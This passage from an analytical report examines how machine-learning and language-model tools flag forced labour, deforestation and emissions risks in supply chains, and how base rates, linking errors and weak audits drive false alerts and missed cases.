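Kestrel Bay's suspicion of Tarsin began with a local news story, which a language model picked out and summarised. Mendez Guzman and colleagues built an open collection of articles for training software to do this. They gathered 989 English-language articles from 2019 to 2021 that three specialist repositories had filed under forced labour or labour exploitation. Two annotators recorded which ILO indicators each article described and highlighted the passages supporting their choice. On 100 articles that both read, their F1 score for agreement was 0.81, meaning they agreed on roughly two-thirds of the labels either of them assigned.

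Only 43% of the articles described any indicator by the researchers' count, though the subsets in their experiments imply 54%. Many articles discussed forced labour in a country or industry without describing what anyone had done to a worker. A tool that searches for the phrase "forced labour" would collect all of these and could link them to any company they name.

The researchers then trained six small language models on about four-fifths of the articles and tested them on the rest. The best, XLNet, had an average F1 score of 0.51. It scored 0.75 for restriction of movement and 0.68 for abusive conditions, but only 0.22 for retention of identity documents, the abuse alleged at Tarsin. Just 31 articles in the collection described that abuse, so the test set probably included about six of them, and a different six might have given a very different score.

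XLNet also identified the complete set of indicators correctly for 51% of articles. A program that never reported an indicator would have scored about the same, because roughly half of the articles had none. When the researchers kept only articles with at least one indicator, XLNet's share of exact matches fell to 6%.

Today's language models would very probably do better. The articles averaged almost 5,000 words, more than many models of that generation could process at once. But even a perfect model could only extract what a journalist wrote. The labels also cover what happened but not which company or factory was responsible, so linking a story to a mill takes a separate step, with the problems of matching names.

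Wang, Montabon and Rozier (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains*, tried to find combinations of facts that point to forced labour. Their neurosymbolic method combines a language model, which reads text, with a program that applies explicit logical rules. The researchers manually sorted more than 340 articles from 2016 to 2024 and identified 125 incidents. They recorded up to 25 features of each incident, such as the product, the country and whether the firm housed its workers.

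For the automated version, the researchers had GPT-4 suggest search terms, then applied a tree of questions to each article the search found. The first question is whether the article mentions forced labour. If not, every later question scores zero. Otherwise, the software moves on to questions about the product and other details, and the article's relevance is the share of questions answered yes. The researchers set the cut-off according to how many articles they wanted and what proportion they expected to be relevant. They give no figures for how often the software agreed with the human readers.

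The next step is to search for logical rules that fit cases of forced labour but not other cases. In artificial data that the team had made earlier, the program found one rule that a product crosses a border and either comes from a high-risk country or is itself high-risk. The team cannot yet test this rule on the real incidents, because all 125 involve forced labour and so cannot show whether the rule also matches cases without it.

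The rule is also very broad, and it mostly reflects country and sector risk rather than evidence about a particular supplier. Wang and colleagues count a country as high-risk if it scores 50 or less on Transparency International's corruption index, as most countries do. Kestrel Bay's shirts would match because a factory in Bangladesh sews them for export, however well it treats its workers. Yet the rule would miss one of the real incidents, in which American prosecutors charged 24 people over migrants forced to pick onions in Georgia. The researchers had marked both the country and the product as not high-risk.

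News coverage also limits the choice of features. The team wanted to count how often a company moved premises, since frequent moves might suggest it had something to hide, but dropped the idea because no article contained the information.

### Job advertisements

Recruiters have to advertise, so deception can leave a public trace before anyone starts work. In *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) obtained 164 online advertisements that had led people into forced labour. Two anti-slavery organisations, one in Britain and one working in Nepal and Bangladesh, had confirmed each outcome through their own casework, which is much better evidence than a researcher's opinion that an advertisement looks suspicious. For comparison, the team collected 300 advertisements from employers that the organisations' experts had vetted.

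Software measured each advertisement's readability, searched its text for words such as "visa" and "WhatsApp", and assessed the sharpness and colours of its pictures. The researchers trained several models on 371 advertisements and tested them on the other 93, of which 33 were deceptive. Among the models that left out hard-to-interpret language features, the best had an AUROC of 0.992. It caught all 33 deceptive advertisements, and its F1 score implies about four false alarms among the 60 legitimate ones. A model that used only suspicious keywords had an AUROC of 0.867.

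In a simulation, an analyst working down the model's ranked list would have to read 32 advertisements to find 90% of the deceptive ones, compared with 79 if the advertisements were ranked by the number of suspicious keywords.

Some familiar warning signs did not help identify deceptive advertisements. Spelling mistakes were about equally common in deceptive and legitimate advertisements, and urgent language was more common in the legitimate ones. The deceptive advertisements had simpler vocabulary and blurrier pictures. Nearly half (48.8%) mentioned visas or sponsorship, compared with 3.7% of the legitimate ones, and 28.7% mentioned work permits, which none of the legitimate ones did.

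Those last figures suggest that the test was too easy. Siraj and colleagues chose legitimate advertisements from similar industries and migration routes, but they attribute the visa gap to exploiters recruiting migrants while legitimate employers mostly filled domestic jobs. If so, the model partly learned to distinguish jobs abroad from jobs at home, and an honest farm that sponsors seasonal workers' visas would look suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that using vetted employers may have made the two groups easier to separate, and that the model may falsely flag small firms whose advertisements have plain English and poor photographs. They recommend checking high-scoring advertisements further instead of removing them automatically.

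Recruiters can now also use a language model to rewrite their advertisements in professional English, which would make vocabulary, the detection model's most important signal, less useful. References to visas are harder to disguise because recruiters need to include them.

To use a deceptive job advertisement in supply-chain monitoring, someone must still connect it to a workplace. The researchers' invented example of a typical one offers factory work abroad and gives a WhatsApp number but no company name. A retailer could not tell from this advertisement whether the workers would end up at Tarsin.

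### Fishing vessels

Outsiders can follow a fishing vessel's movements, which is unusual for a workplace. Many large vessels carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's position to prevent collisions, and satellites record the signals. A model might detect signs of forced labour in these records if captains who use it stay at sea longer to avoid inspectors or make crews fish for more hours.

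McDonald and colleagues tested this idea on 16,261 longliners (which trail long lines of baited hooks), trawlers (which drag nets) and squid jiggers (which catch squid at night with moving lures), using data from 2012 to 2018. For each vessel and year, they calculated up to 27 features, including engine power, distance from port, fishing hours and meetings with other ships. They compiled a list of 193 vessels with signs of forced labour from press, NGO and official reports, but only 58 had broadcast enough positions to follow. After they matched cases to years and vessel types, only 22 examples remained, though another part of the paper gives 21.

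An ordinary classifier would also need examples of vessels without forced labour, and nobody had a list of those. The researchers therefore used positive-unlabelled learning, which treated vessels without a reported case as unlabelled because forced labour on them might have gone undiscovered. They trained many models, each on the known cases and a small random sample of the other vessels, and combined the results.

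The models identified 92% to 100% of the known cases, depending on the assumptions. They also classified 14% to 26% of all the vessels as high-risk in at least one year. An estimated 57,000 to 100,000 people worked on those vessels, although the researchers say only that many of them may have been victims.

In *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a "proof of concept"*, Swartz, Cisneros-Montemayor and colleagues (2021) objected to the small dataset, the assumptions and the validation, and warned that the results could misinform policy. McDonald, Costello and colleagues answered in *Reply to Swartz et al* that they had spent more than a year looking for reported cases and had found no public list of vessels free of forced labour. They had tested each model on cases left out of its training, and they pointed out that "high-risk" did not mean a particular probability. They accepted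 the ethical concern and called for further validation.

Two years later, *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries* (Joo, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) listed six technical flaws in the earlier study, including a biased cut-off and the lack of any test on vessels believed to be innocent. Three of the original researchers took part, so this was a careful revision rather than an independent check. The team raised the number of positive examples to 72 and added purse seiners, which surround fish with a net. They also kept all cases from the same news report together, either in training or in testing, because the model could otherwise have seemed to recognise forced labour when it had only recognised a sister ship of a vessel in the training data.

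The new model caught 64 of the 72 known cases, a recall of 0.89. The breakdown by type of vessel is more revealing.

| Type of vessel | Known cases caught | Share of all vessel-years flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Longliners | 40 of 40 | 79% |
| Squid jiggers | 14 of 14 | 93% |
| Purse seiners | 5 of 7 | 63% |
| Trawlers | 5 of 11 | 6% |

The model's perfect recall for squid jiggers means very little, because it flagged 93% of them. Flagging that share at random would catch all 14 cases about a third of the time. Its perfect recall for longliners is very unlikely to be luck, but flagging the same share of them at random would still catch 79% of the known cases on average. For trawlers, the model caught 45% of the known cases, which Joo and colleagues regard as poor recall, but it flagged only 6% of the fleet. If 11 cases are enough to go by, a flag is therefore more informative for trawlers than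 for the other two vessel types.

The model also cleared 98% of a group of 53 trawlers that government inspectors had certified as providing decent working conditions. But it clears 94% of trawlers overall, so a model that flagged 6% of them at random would do at least as well about one time in five. None of the 53 sailed under an Asian flag, and the team had no certified longliners, squid jiggers or purse seiners to test. To check whether the model was fair, Joo and colleagues compared its recall for Asian and other vessels and found it similar, at 0.88 and 0.92. That comparison covers only reported offenders, so it cannot show whether the model wrongly flags innocent Asian vessels more often than others.

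The model flagged 28% of vessel-years. The researchers could not estimate how many vessels use forced labour, only the highest share that would fit their data. For example, if half of the known cases score above 0.9 and undiscovered cases resemble them, half of the undiscovered cases should also score above 0.9. If only 14% of the other vessels score that high, undiscovered cases can make up at most 28% of those vessels, since half of 28% is 14%. The researchers set the cut-off to flag roughly this maximum share, so the model probably flags too many vessels by design. The maximum also depends on the known cases being typical, and the researchers say that journalists' and NGOs' interests and contacts shaped which cases came to light.

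They also report "confidence" above 80% for 94% of the classifications. Confidence here measures how consistently repeated runs of the model put a vessel on the same side of the cut-off, so a flag with 90% confidence does not mean a 90% chance of forced labour.

The biggest gap is in the tracking data. Joo and colleagues could match only 72 of 358 reported cases to usable AIS data. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* likewise cites a review in which only about a quarter of some 200 vessels with reported forced labour had broadcast their positions. Radar satellites can detect ships that do not broadcast, but an image of an unidentified ship does not provide a year of its movements. The original study's cases mostly involved isolation, confinement and abusive conditions, and only one report mentioned debt bondage, so a crew trapped by debt on a ship with a normal schedule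 could easily go unnoticed.

Joo and colleagues therefore recommend using the model to choose which ships to inspect in port when there is no better information, but rule out using it as evidence in court. Global Fishing Watch, the non-profit that provides the tracking data, likewise states in *A Call for Collaboration to Tackle Forced Labor in Fishing* that satellites cannot identify forced labour at sea with certainty. A seafood company that dropped every flagged supplier would be using the model for a purpose its developers never tested.

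### Social audits and worker surveys

The traditional alternative to data analysis is a social audit, in which an auditor spends a day or more at a factory, inspects the building and dormitories, checks payroll and working-time records, and interviews some of the workers. An auditor can find a locked fire exit that no dataset would reveal. But the factory usually knows roughly when the auditor is coming, managers can prepare a second set of records, and workers may fear that their answers will reach their employer.

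Certification has failed in well-documented cases. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, only weeks after the factory was certified under SA8000, a widely used social standard. In fishing, Global Labor Justice's *Seafood Working Group Calls for MSC Accountability on Forced Labor* (2025), a letter from campaigners, complains of forced labour on vessels in fisheries certified by the Marine Stewardship Council, though the certificate is best known as a label for sustainable fishing. More generally, Siraj and colleagues find that audits concentrate on the workplace and largely overlook recruitment, where debts and false promises often begin.

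Such cases show that audits miss abuse but not how often. Measuring that requires a second, more reliable check of the same sites, which is rare for labour conditions. The clearest experiment concerns pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Independent teams repeated the measurements and found that auditors had often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers also assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Many labour audits have the same conflict of interest, but some labour abuses, such as a supervisor's threats, cannot be measured again later.

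Worker surveys avoid some of these problems, especially if workers can answer by phone, anonymously and away from the factory, but they need a large enough sample. Suppose Tarsin has 400 workers and withholds the passports of 20. A survey of 30 workers chosen at random would miss all 20 about one time in five. If only half of the affected workers dared to tell the truth, the survey would find nothing nearly half the time. A real sample may be worse than a random one, because workers without a phone or a day off are harder to reach and more likely to be abused. A survey that finds no complaints is therefore much weaker evidence than one in which several workers independently describe the same abuse.

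Developers can also use audits and surveys as training labels for software. If 100 of 1,000 factories use forced labour and auditors catch 40 of them, a model using the audit results would be trained on 60 abusive factories labelled as clean. If the developer also tested the model against those results, a perfect score would mean that it missed the same 60. Joo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the certified trawlers only for testing. They reasoned that a single inspection in port could not guarantee decent treatment during months at sea.

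### Farm plots and forest maps

A tool can check for deforestation at the site itself. The EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023 bans products from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many goods made from them. Cotton is not on the list, so Kestrel Bay's shirts are exempt.

Lawmakers have twice postponed the regulation. Under the amendment of December 2025, large and medium-sized companies must comply from 30 December 2026, and most micro and small ones from 30 June 2027. The amendment also requires only the company that first places a product on the market to file a due-diligence statement, lets very small producers in low-risk countries file a simplified declaration, and exempts printed products such as books.

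The statement normally has to include the coordinates of every plot where the commodity grew. Suppose a company imports coffee from a one-hectare farm. A monitoring tool would typically proceed as follows:

1. It places the farm's coordinates on a map of forests at the end of 2020.
2. If the map shows no forest there, the plot passes.
3. If the map shows forest, the tool compares satellite images from before and after the cut-off date to look for lost trees.
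4. An analyst checks whether farming replaced the forest, using sharper images, land records or a visit.

Small errors in location can make the comparison unreliable. The regulation requires coordinates with at least six decimal places, which correspond to about 11 centimetres, but a phone's position is commonly wrong by several metres. For plots of up to four hectares, the regulation allows a single point instead of boundaries. A four-hectare circle around that point has a radius of about 113 metres, so a tool that checks the whole circle may wrongly attribute a neighbour's clearing to a smallholder.

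Researchers have measured the accuracy of forest maps far more thoroughly than that of any labour model. Hansen and colleagues published the first global map of forest loss at 30-metre resolution in *Science* in 2013, and checked it against a sample of locations that people had examined in detail. About 13% of the mapped loss was false, and the map missed about 12% of the real loss. It gave the right year about three-quarters of the time and was nearly always within a year. This is excellent for most purposes, but the regulation allows a clearing in December 2020 and not one in January 2021. The accuracy figures are also global, and accuracy varies by region. One hectare covers only about eleven of the map's pixels.

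Much of the remaining trouble comes from how the regulation defines a forest. It counts land of more than half a hectare with trees over five metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground, but excludes land mainly used for farming. Shaded coffee farms and cocoa, rubber and oil-palm plantations therefore do not count as forest. From above, a shaded coffee farm can look almost exactly like a forest. Critics of the 2013 map soon pointed out that it treated plantations as forest, because it measured tree cover regardless of what the trees were for.

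This confusion causes both false flags and missed deforestation. If the 2020 map shows a 40-year-old shaded coffee farm as forest, a tool that detects coffee there now may wrongly flag the farmer for deforestation. A tool that detects only tree loss would not flag this farmer, but it would also miss one who planted coffee under a natural forest in 2023 and left the tall trees standing, although converting forest to farming counts as deforestation. Routine felling of old rubber trees or oil palms to replant the same crop can also look like deforestation. Smallholders with mixed farms are especially likely to be falsely flagged, and may have no documents proving the age of their coffee bushes.

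The European Commission's research centre has published its own map of forests as they stood in 2020, with a resolution of ten metres. The Commission treats the map as an aid with no legal force, so a coffee plot inside a mapped forest needs further checks but is not automatically in breach.

### Estimated supplier emissions

For greenhouse-gas emissions, a tool often has no evidence from the supplier, so it usually multiplies what a company spends by the sector's average emissions per euro. If Kestrel Bay spent €200,000 on cloth and the average were 0.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro, both invented figures, the estimate would be 160 tonnes. A 10% price rise would increase it to 176 tonnes without any change at the mill, and it would stay the same if Velmar replaced its coal boiler with solar power. Such estimates can show which categories of purchases to examine first, but not whether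 one weaver emits less than another. Companies' own climate reports could help, though a well-written report does not necessarily mean low emissions. *Chitchat with AI* (Hang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score companies' answers to a climate survey from 2010 to 2020, but the scores measure the quality of disclosure rather than emissions.

### Why forest loss is easier to verify than coercion

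Forest clearance stays visible for years. If a farmer disputes a deforestation flag, an analyst can compare images from before and after the cut-off date, or send someone to check whether the coffee bushes are three years old or thirty. Labour abuse can be easier to hide. A mill that keeps its workers' passports can return them on the morning of an audit and collect them again that evening. The workers may be the only witnesses, and they may have good reason to stay silent.

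The Deforestation Regulation requires products to be deforestation-free and to comply with the law of the country where they were produced, including its rules on labour rights. A satellite image may be enough to show that nobody cleared forest for a coffee farm, but it cannot show whether the pickers were free to leave.

Maps of forest loss are easier to test than tools that flag forced labour on fishing vessels. Researchers can closely study a random sample of locations, including some where the map shows no loss, to find both false alarms and missed cases. McDonald and colleagues suggested inspecting vessels at random for the same purpose, but warned that this would be expensive, difficult to organise and potentially dangerous for crews and inspectors. Without such inspections, nobody can say what share of the flagged longliners and squid jiggers use forced labour.

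## False alerts and missed cases

Kestrel Bay's tool flags Tarsin Spinning based on a news story, a name match and a chain of supplier links, any of which could be wrong. An error can put an innocent mill under suspicion, or wrongly link the shirts to a mill that there is still good reason to suspect.

### Six kinds of false flag

| What is wrong | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong firm | The story about withheld passports concerns another mill owned by Tarsin Group | The address or registration number of the mill in the story |
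| Link that does not exist | Velmar has never bought yarn from Tarsin | Velmar's purchase records |
| Link that has ended | Velmar stopped buying from Tarsin two years ago | The dates of the last invoices and deliveries |
| Wrong product | Tarsin sells Velmar polyester thread that never goes into the shirts | Product codes and batch records |
| Untrue allegation | The mill never kept anyone's passport | Confidential interviews with workers |
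| Abuse already remedied | Tarsin returned the passports last year and compensated the workers | Confirmation from the workers, and a later check |

The alert is wrong about Tarsin if the story is untrue or concerns another mill. If the mistake is in the supplier link or the product, the alert is wrong only about Kestrel Bay's shirts, and Tarsin's workers may still be without their passports. An analyst who closes both cases as "false positive" loses evidence that another of Tarsin's customers could use.

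Alerts about abuse that has since been remedied are harder to classify. If the mill has returned its workers' passports, a flag implying that it still holds them is wrong. But Kestrel Bay may have sold shirts made while the mill held the passports, and it has reason to check that the practice does not resume.

True but minor findings belong in a separate category. Suppose Tarsin once paid its wages two days late, and the tool flags it for a labour violation. The flag is correct, so counting it as a false positive makes the tool look worse than it is. But if the vendor counts such flags as successes, a tool that mostly finds late wages could look excellent at finding abuse.

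Several minor findings can also together indicate a serious problem. 360info's *Gloves off in Malaysia's modern slavery struggle* describes three audit reports on a maker of surgical gloves. The auditors recorded many problems, including 50 violations of Malaysian labour law, but stated in each report that the factory had no forced labour. A government minister later compared the workers' living conditions to modern slavery.

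### How 10,000 suppliers produce 575 flags

Suppose a company screens 10,000 suppliers, of which 1%, or 100, are violators. The tool has a recall of 80%, so it flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 other suppliers, which makes 495 false flags. The precision is

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 0.14.

The tool classifies 95% of honest suppliers correctly, but only about one in seven of its flags is right. Honest suppliers outnumber violators by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the violators.

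The false-positive rate, in the sense used earlier, is 5%. People who work in compliance often use the term for the share of flags that are false, which is 86%, so a vendor could quote either figure for the same tool.

The next table changes the base rate and then the cut-off. All the numbers are invented.

| Violators among the 10,000 | Cut-off | Recall | Honest suppliers flagged | True flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
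|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Standard | 80% | 5% | 8 | 500 | 2 | 2% |
| 1% | Standard | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 20 | 14% |
| 10% | Standard | 80% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 200 | 64% |
| 30% | Standard | 80% | 5% | 2,400 | 350 | 600 | 87% |
| 1% | Stricter | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | Looser | 95% | 12% | 95 | 1,188 | 5 | 7% |

Precision ranges from 2% to 87% with the same tool and the same cut-off. A vendor that tested its product on spinning mills in a region with widespread forced labour could therefore report much higher precision than a buyer of office furniture would get.

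The base rate also affects how likely an unflagged supplier is to be a violator. If 1% of suppliers are violators, the 9,425 unflagged suppliers include 20 violators, or about one in 470. If 30% are violators, one in 12 unflagged suppliers is a violator. Precision is much better at the higher base rate, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of compliance.

A company choosing a cut-off should look at the flags it would add or lose. Moving from the standard cut-off to the looser one adds 708 flags, of which 15 are correct. That is 2%, well below the 7% average for all flags at the looser cut-off, and means 47 inquiries for each additional violator found.

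Repeated screening increases the number of false flags. If the tool checked every supplier each quarter and its errors were independent, 19% of honest suppliers would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the same faulty record tends to trigger the same flag each time, so fewer suppliers are falsely flagged, but those suppliers are flagged repeatedly.

### Errors along a path

Kestrel Bay's connection to Tarsin consists of three links. If each has a probability of 0.884 of being right, the probability that all three are right is

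0.884³ ≈ 0.69.

Missed links have a larger effect. If the tool finds each real link with a probability of 0.704, it finds the whole path with a probability of

0.704³ ≈ 0.35.

These figures use the precision and recall that Köse and colleagues measured on single web pages about semiconductor firms, and multiplying them assumes that the errors are independent. The tool may well do worse on cotton mills, since fewer of them have informative websites. When the model also had to identify the type and direction of the relationship, recall was 0.648. At that rate, the tool would find only 27% of three-link paths.

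The chance that all three links were right would fall to 24% at the precision of about 0.62 calculated earlier for a less balanced sample.

Whether errors are independent affects the estimate of missed paths more than the estimate of false ones. If each link has a 0.884 probability of being right, the chance that all three links in a path are right is between 0.65 and 0.88, however the errors are related. The chance that the tool finds all three is between 0.11 and 0.70. Errors probably cluster, because a tool can miss the links on both sides of a firm that has no website. A tool may therefore find most paths among large, well-documented firms and hardly any among small mills.

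Supplier links also end over time. *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (Reisch, Borsos and Thurner, 2025) tracked these links from month to month in Hungarian tax data, which match the earlier figure of 55% turnover a year. In a more stable core of the network, 97.9% of links survived each month, or 77.5% a year. Even at that rate, if a tool last confirmed three links a year ago, there is only a 47% chance that all three are still active.

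Whether a link survives depends heavily on how much the firms trade. Only 61% of the smallest links in the core survived from one month to the next, compared with almost 99% of the largest. A tool could use such rates to lower the confidence assigned to a link as its record ages, but this would require the value of the trade, which most commercial databases leave out.

### Measured error rates

Measured rates of false alerts in supplier screening are hard to find. *Cracking the False Positives Puzzle*, by the supplier-screening company Ethixbase360, states that no such statistics exist and instead repeats a professional association's estimate that up to 90% of alerts in sanctions screening are false. A case study by Sayari (2026) claims that analysts at one of America's three largest banks spent up to 95% of their time clearing false positives. It adds that Sayari's software "meaningfully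 reduced" the number of false positives, but gives no figure.

Both companies sell a remedy for false positives, and "up to" gives only a maximum. A share of analysts' time also differs from a share of alerts, since some alerts take much longer to clear than others. The figures are close to the 86% in the example above, but they concern banks, so they are weak evidence about spinning mills.

One part of the problem, matching names, has been properly measured. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from American sanctions lists. They compared each with an identical copy, a harmless variation, a similar entry that should not match, and an unrelated one. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." GPT-4o helped to write the variations,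 and the researchers reviewed them.

The researchers scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100, using eight language models and several methods that compare spelling, including Jaro–Winkler. The spelling methods gave similar scores to harmless variations and to entries that should not match. As the cut-off rose from 80 to 95, their precision improved but their recall fell sharply. The language models gave most pairs a score close to 0 or 100, so the cut-off hardly affected their results. Across these cut-offs, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best spelling method and found about 11% more of the true matches.

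The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than the spelling method. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade that used the spelling method for easy cases and a language model only for uncertain ones. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. However, they set the boundaries for "uncertain" by looking at screening results, so the cascade might do worse on new names.

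The test differs from real screening in ways that matter for suppliers. Half of the pairs were true matches by design, whereas very few firms on a typical supplier list are under sanctions. The names came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, while the most common original languages on the American lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The instructions used to generate each pair also determined whether it counted as a match. If a real firm changed one letter of its name to escape sanctions, its old and new names would look just like a pair that the test counts as two different firms.

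Better name matching also removes only the false flags that concern the wrong firm, not those that come from bad links, old records or untrue stories. If a third of the 495 false flags, or 165, concern the wrong firm, removing 92% of those would leave 343 false flags and raise precision from 14% to just 19%.

*How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), from the sanctions-data provider OpenSanctions, argues that false positives are only a small burden if no person has to read them. That is true of false positives the software dismisses correctly, but if it dismisses a real match, no reviewer can catch the mistake and the case is missed.

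### Suppliers that nobody checks

A company that investigates all 575 flags will find that about 80 were correct. It will learn nothing about the 20 violators among the unflagged suppliers, so it can calculate the tool's precision but not its recall. If it checked these suppliers in random order, it would need about 450 checks on average to find the first violator. Few companies would pay for that, though careful sampling can reduce the work.

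Even the precision, the share of flags that are correct, is often unknown, because a company may drop a flagged supplier without finding out whether the flag was right. If the database then records the case as resolved, the vendor may count it as a success.

Uneven scrutiny distorts the records further. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 spinning mills, of which 50 use forced labour. Inspectors visit 400 mills in the north and 40 in the south, and recognise every case they encounter. They will find about 20 cases in the north and two in the south. A model that learns from the number of cases will rate northern mills ten times as risky, and the company will send even more inspectors there. Dividing the cases by the number of visits would show the same 5% in both regions. News stories and NGO reports can't be corrected this way, because nobody records how many factories journalists and NGOs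 checked without finding anything wrong.

Buyers may respond by moving to places with less scrutiny. After campaigners and American customs officials focused on Malaysian factories making medical gloves, buyers sourced more gloves from China. Brown et al. (2024), in a report on protective equipment, suggest that this shift may be an unintended result of the focus on Malaysia. A buyer that moved would probably see fewer flags, but because independent inspection is harder in China, that would not mean workers were treated better.

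### An allegation that looked false

The dispute over ATA IMS, a Malaysian electronics manufacturer, shows how the classification of an apparent false positive can change. ATA had more than 8,000 employees, about half of them foreign, and earned about 80% of its revenue from the appliance company Dyson. *ATA IMS* (Loy, Foo and Lim, 2022) compiles a timeline from published reports.

In November 2019, the campaigner Andy Hall wrote to Dyson about complaints from ATA's workers. Dyson reportedly replied that its audits contradicted them. In June 2021, the Sunday Mirror reported that foreign workers lived in squalor, with 60 people to a room. ATA responded with a video of clean dormitories, and Dyson said it was confident, based on its regular audits, that the claims were false. The newspaper apologised. An analyst reviewing a flag on ATA that summer would have had good grounds to close it as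 a false allegation.

In November 2021, Dyson announced that it was ending the contract. By then a whistleblower had come forward, and the auditing firm Elevate had conducted an audit that included interviews with more than 2,000 staff. Elevate reported excessive hours, recruitment fees that had not been repaid to workers, and employees without valid visas. According to Human Rights Watch's *Workers Sue Dyson* (2022), a Dyson representative said the company had conducted six audits between November 2019 and June 2021. Human Rights Watch added that none of the reports was public.

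Coaching may explain why the problems took so long to emerge. Free Malaysia Today's *Dyson’s split with ATA stokes concerns over job losses* (2021) describes a message in which a supervisor told staff to tell auditors that they did not work on Sundays and did no more than three hours of overtime a day. Payslips and workers' accounts showed regular Sunday work and up to six hours of overtime. Employees also said managers had the plant cleaned before audits and asked workers without permits to stay away.

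The facts are still in dispute. ATA called the audit findings inconclusive and denied keeping passports, but accepted that a few managers had allowed illegal overtime and that one supervisor had coached employees. Dyson denied all the allegations made by former workers who were preparing to sue it in 2022, according to *Migrant workers issue legal claim against Dyson for alleged forced labour*, by the workers' lawyers, Leigh Day.

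A vendor that tested its tool against the evidence available in July 2021 would have counted a flag on ATA as a false positive, but with the evidence from November it would have counted the same flag as correct. Retraining the tool between those dates would have taught it to ignore similar warnings.

The case also shows how false assurance can delay action. In 2019, Dyson could dismiss the workers' complaints as factually wrong because its audits of ATA seemed to contradict them, and it did not act for two more years. Without the audits, it would have had less reason to reject the complaints. A clean result from a monitoring tool could cause a similar delay if managers treat it as proof that later complaints are untrue.

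### What false alerts cost

False alerts affect reviewers first. If each of the 575 flags took two hours to investigate, reviewers would need 1,150 hours, or about seven months of one person's work, and would spend 990 of those hours on compliant suppliers. Ethixbase360 warns that small compliance teams build up backlogs. A reviewer who has closed 20 false flags in a row may also give the next one less attention. If tired reviewers wrongly closed one in ten of the correct flags, the number of missed violators would rise from 20 to 28.

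The harm a false alert does to a supplier depends on how the buyer responds. A request for invoices takes a few hours of an honest mill's time, but a cancelled contract may force it to close. A sharp fall in orders can hurt suppliers and workers as much as full termination, according to *Responsible Disengagement*, guidance from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and NGOs.

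Clothing buyers responded to the American tariffs of 2025 by pausing or cancelling orders and asking for lower prices. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Commercial priorities, human costs* reports that the shock harmed workers directly. A mill that loses its orders because of a mistaken flag faces the same problem, and may not know why it lost them.

### What happens to workers when buyers leave

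Workers can lose out even when the flag is right. After Dyson's announcement, ATA workers and local shopkeepers said they feared for their livelihoods. Dhan Kumar Limbu, a former ATA worker who had passed information to Hall's investigators, had since returned to Nepal. He told reporters that the aim had been better conditions and rest days, and that Dyson should have stayed to ensure them: "But now with Dyson's decision, people will lose jobs." Dyson had given six months' notice, which it hoped would push ATA to improve and allow an orderly withdrawal. These interviews took place within weeks of the announcement, so they are evidence of what people expected rather than of how many jobs were lost.

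The strongest measurements come from mining in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Section 1502 of America's Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required companies to investigate whether their tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold came from the country's conflict zone and might have financed armed groups. The law did not ban these purchases, but *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) reports that many companies stopped buying tin, tungsten and tantalum from the entire zone because that was easier than finding out which mines were free of armed groups.

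The zone had 213 mines producing these three metals, and an armed group was present at 34.3% of them. A buyer that avoided the whole zone was in effect flagging all 213 mines, and correctly flagging roughly 73.

Parker and colleagues studied infant deaths in villages in the zone within 20 kilometres of such a mine. They compared changes there with changes in villages farther from the mines and in villages near similar mines outside the zone. They estimated that the policy raised infant deaths in the affected villages from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. Deaths also rose near mines where no armed group had been present. They found no such effect near gold mines, which the boycott largely spared. Mothers in the affected villages were less likely to sleep under a bed net than expected from the comparison villages, which fits a loss of income or poorer access to health goods.

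The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Only 23 of the surveyed villages were in the zone and near one of these mines. The results also include the effect of a Congolese government ban on small-scale mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Parker and colleagues think the ban was probably a response to the American law. Still, the contrast with gold makes it hard to attribute the increase to a general decline in health.

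Estimates of the jobs lost are much rougher. Seay's *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502* gives a range from tens of thousands to 2 million miners, and the upper figure is more than twice the roughly 785,000 who worked in the region's small mines before the law. Toby Whitney, who led the drafting of the section, defended it in Marketplace's *The long arms of a U.S. law reach Congo* (2014), arguing that breaking up a black market was bound to cause some dislocation and that a chance of peace was worth some of it. That argument is weakest for the two-thirds of mines where no armed group was present.

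Companies left the Congo because of a law and a map of the conflict zone, and no software was involved. A monitoring tool could have the same effect if it raised the risk score of every supplier in a country and buyers dropped any supplier whose score passed a limit.

Import bans aimed at particular firms have a more mixed record. Gonzalez De Aguinaga (2025), in *Effectiveness of forced labour import bans (updated)*, found limited and conflicting evidence on lost jobs and wages. Some allege that American bans on Malaysian glove makers hurt workers, but a systematic analysis of cases under the same law found no evidence of such harm. When authorities required companies to remedy the abuse, workers received money.

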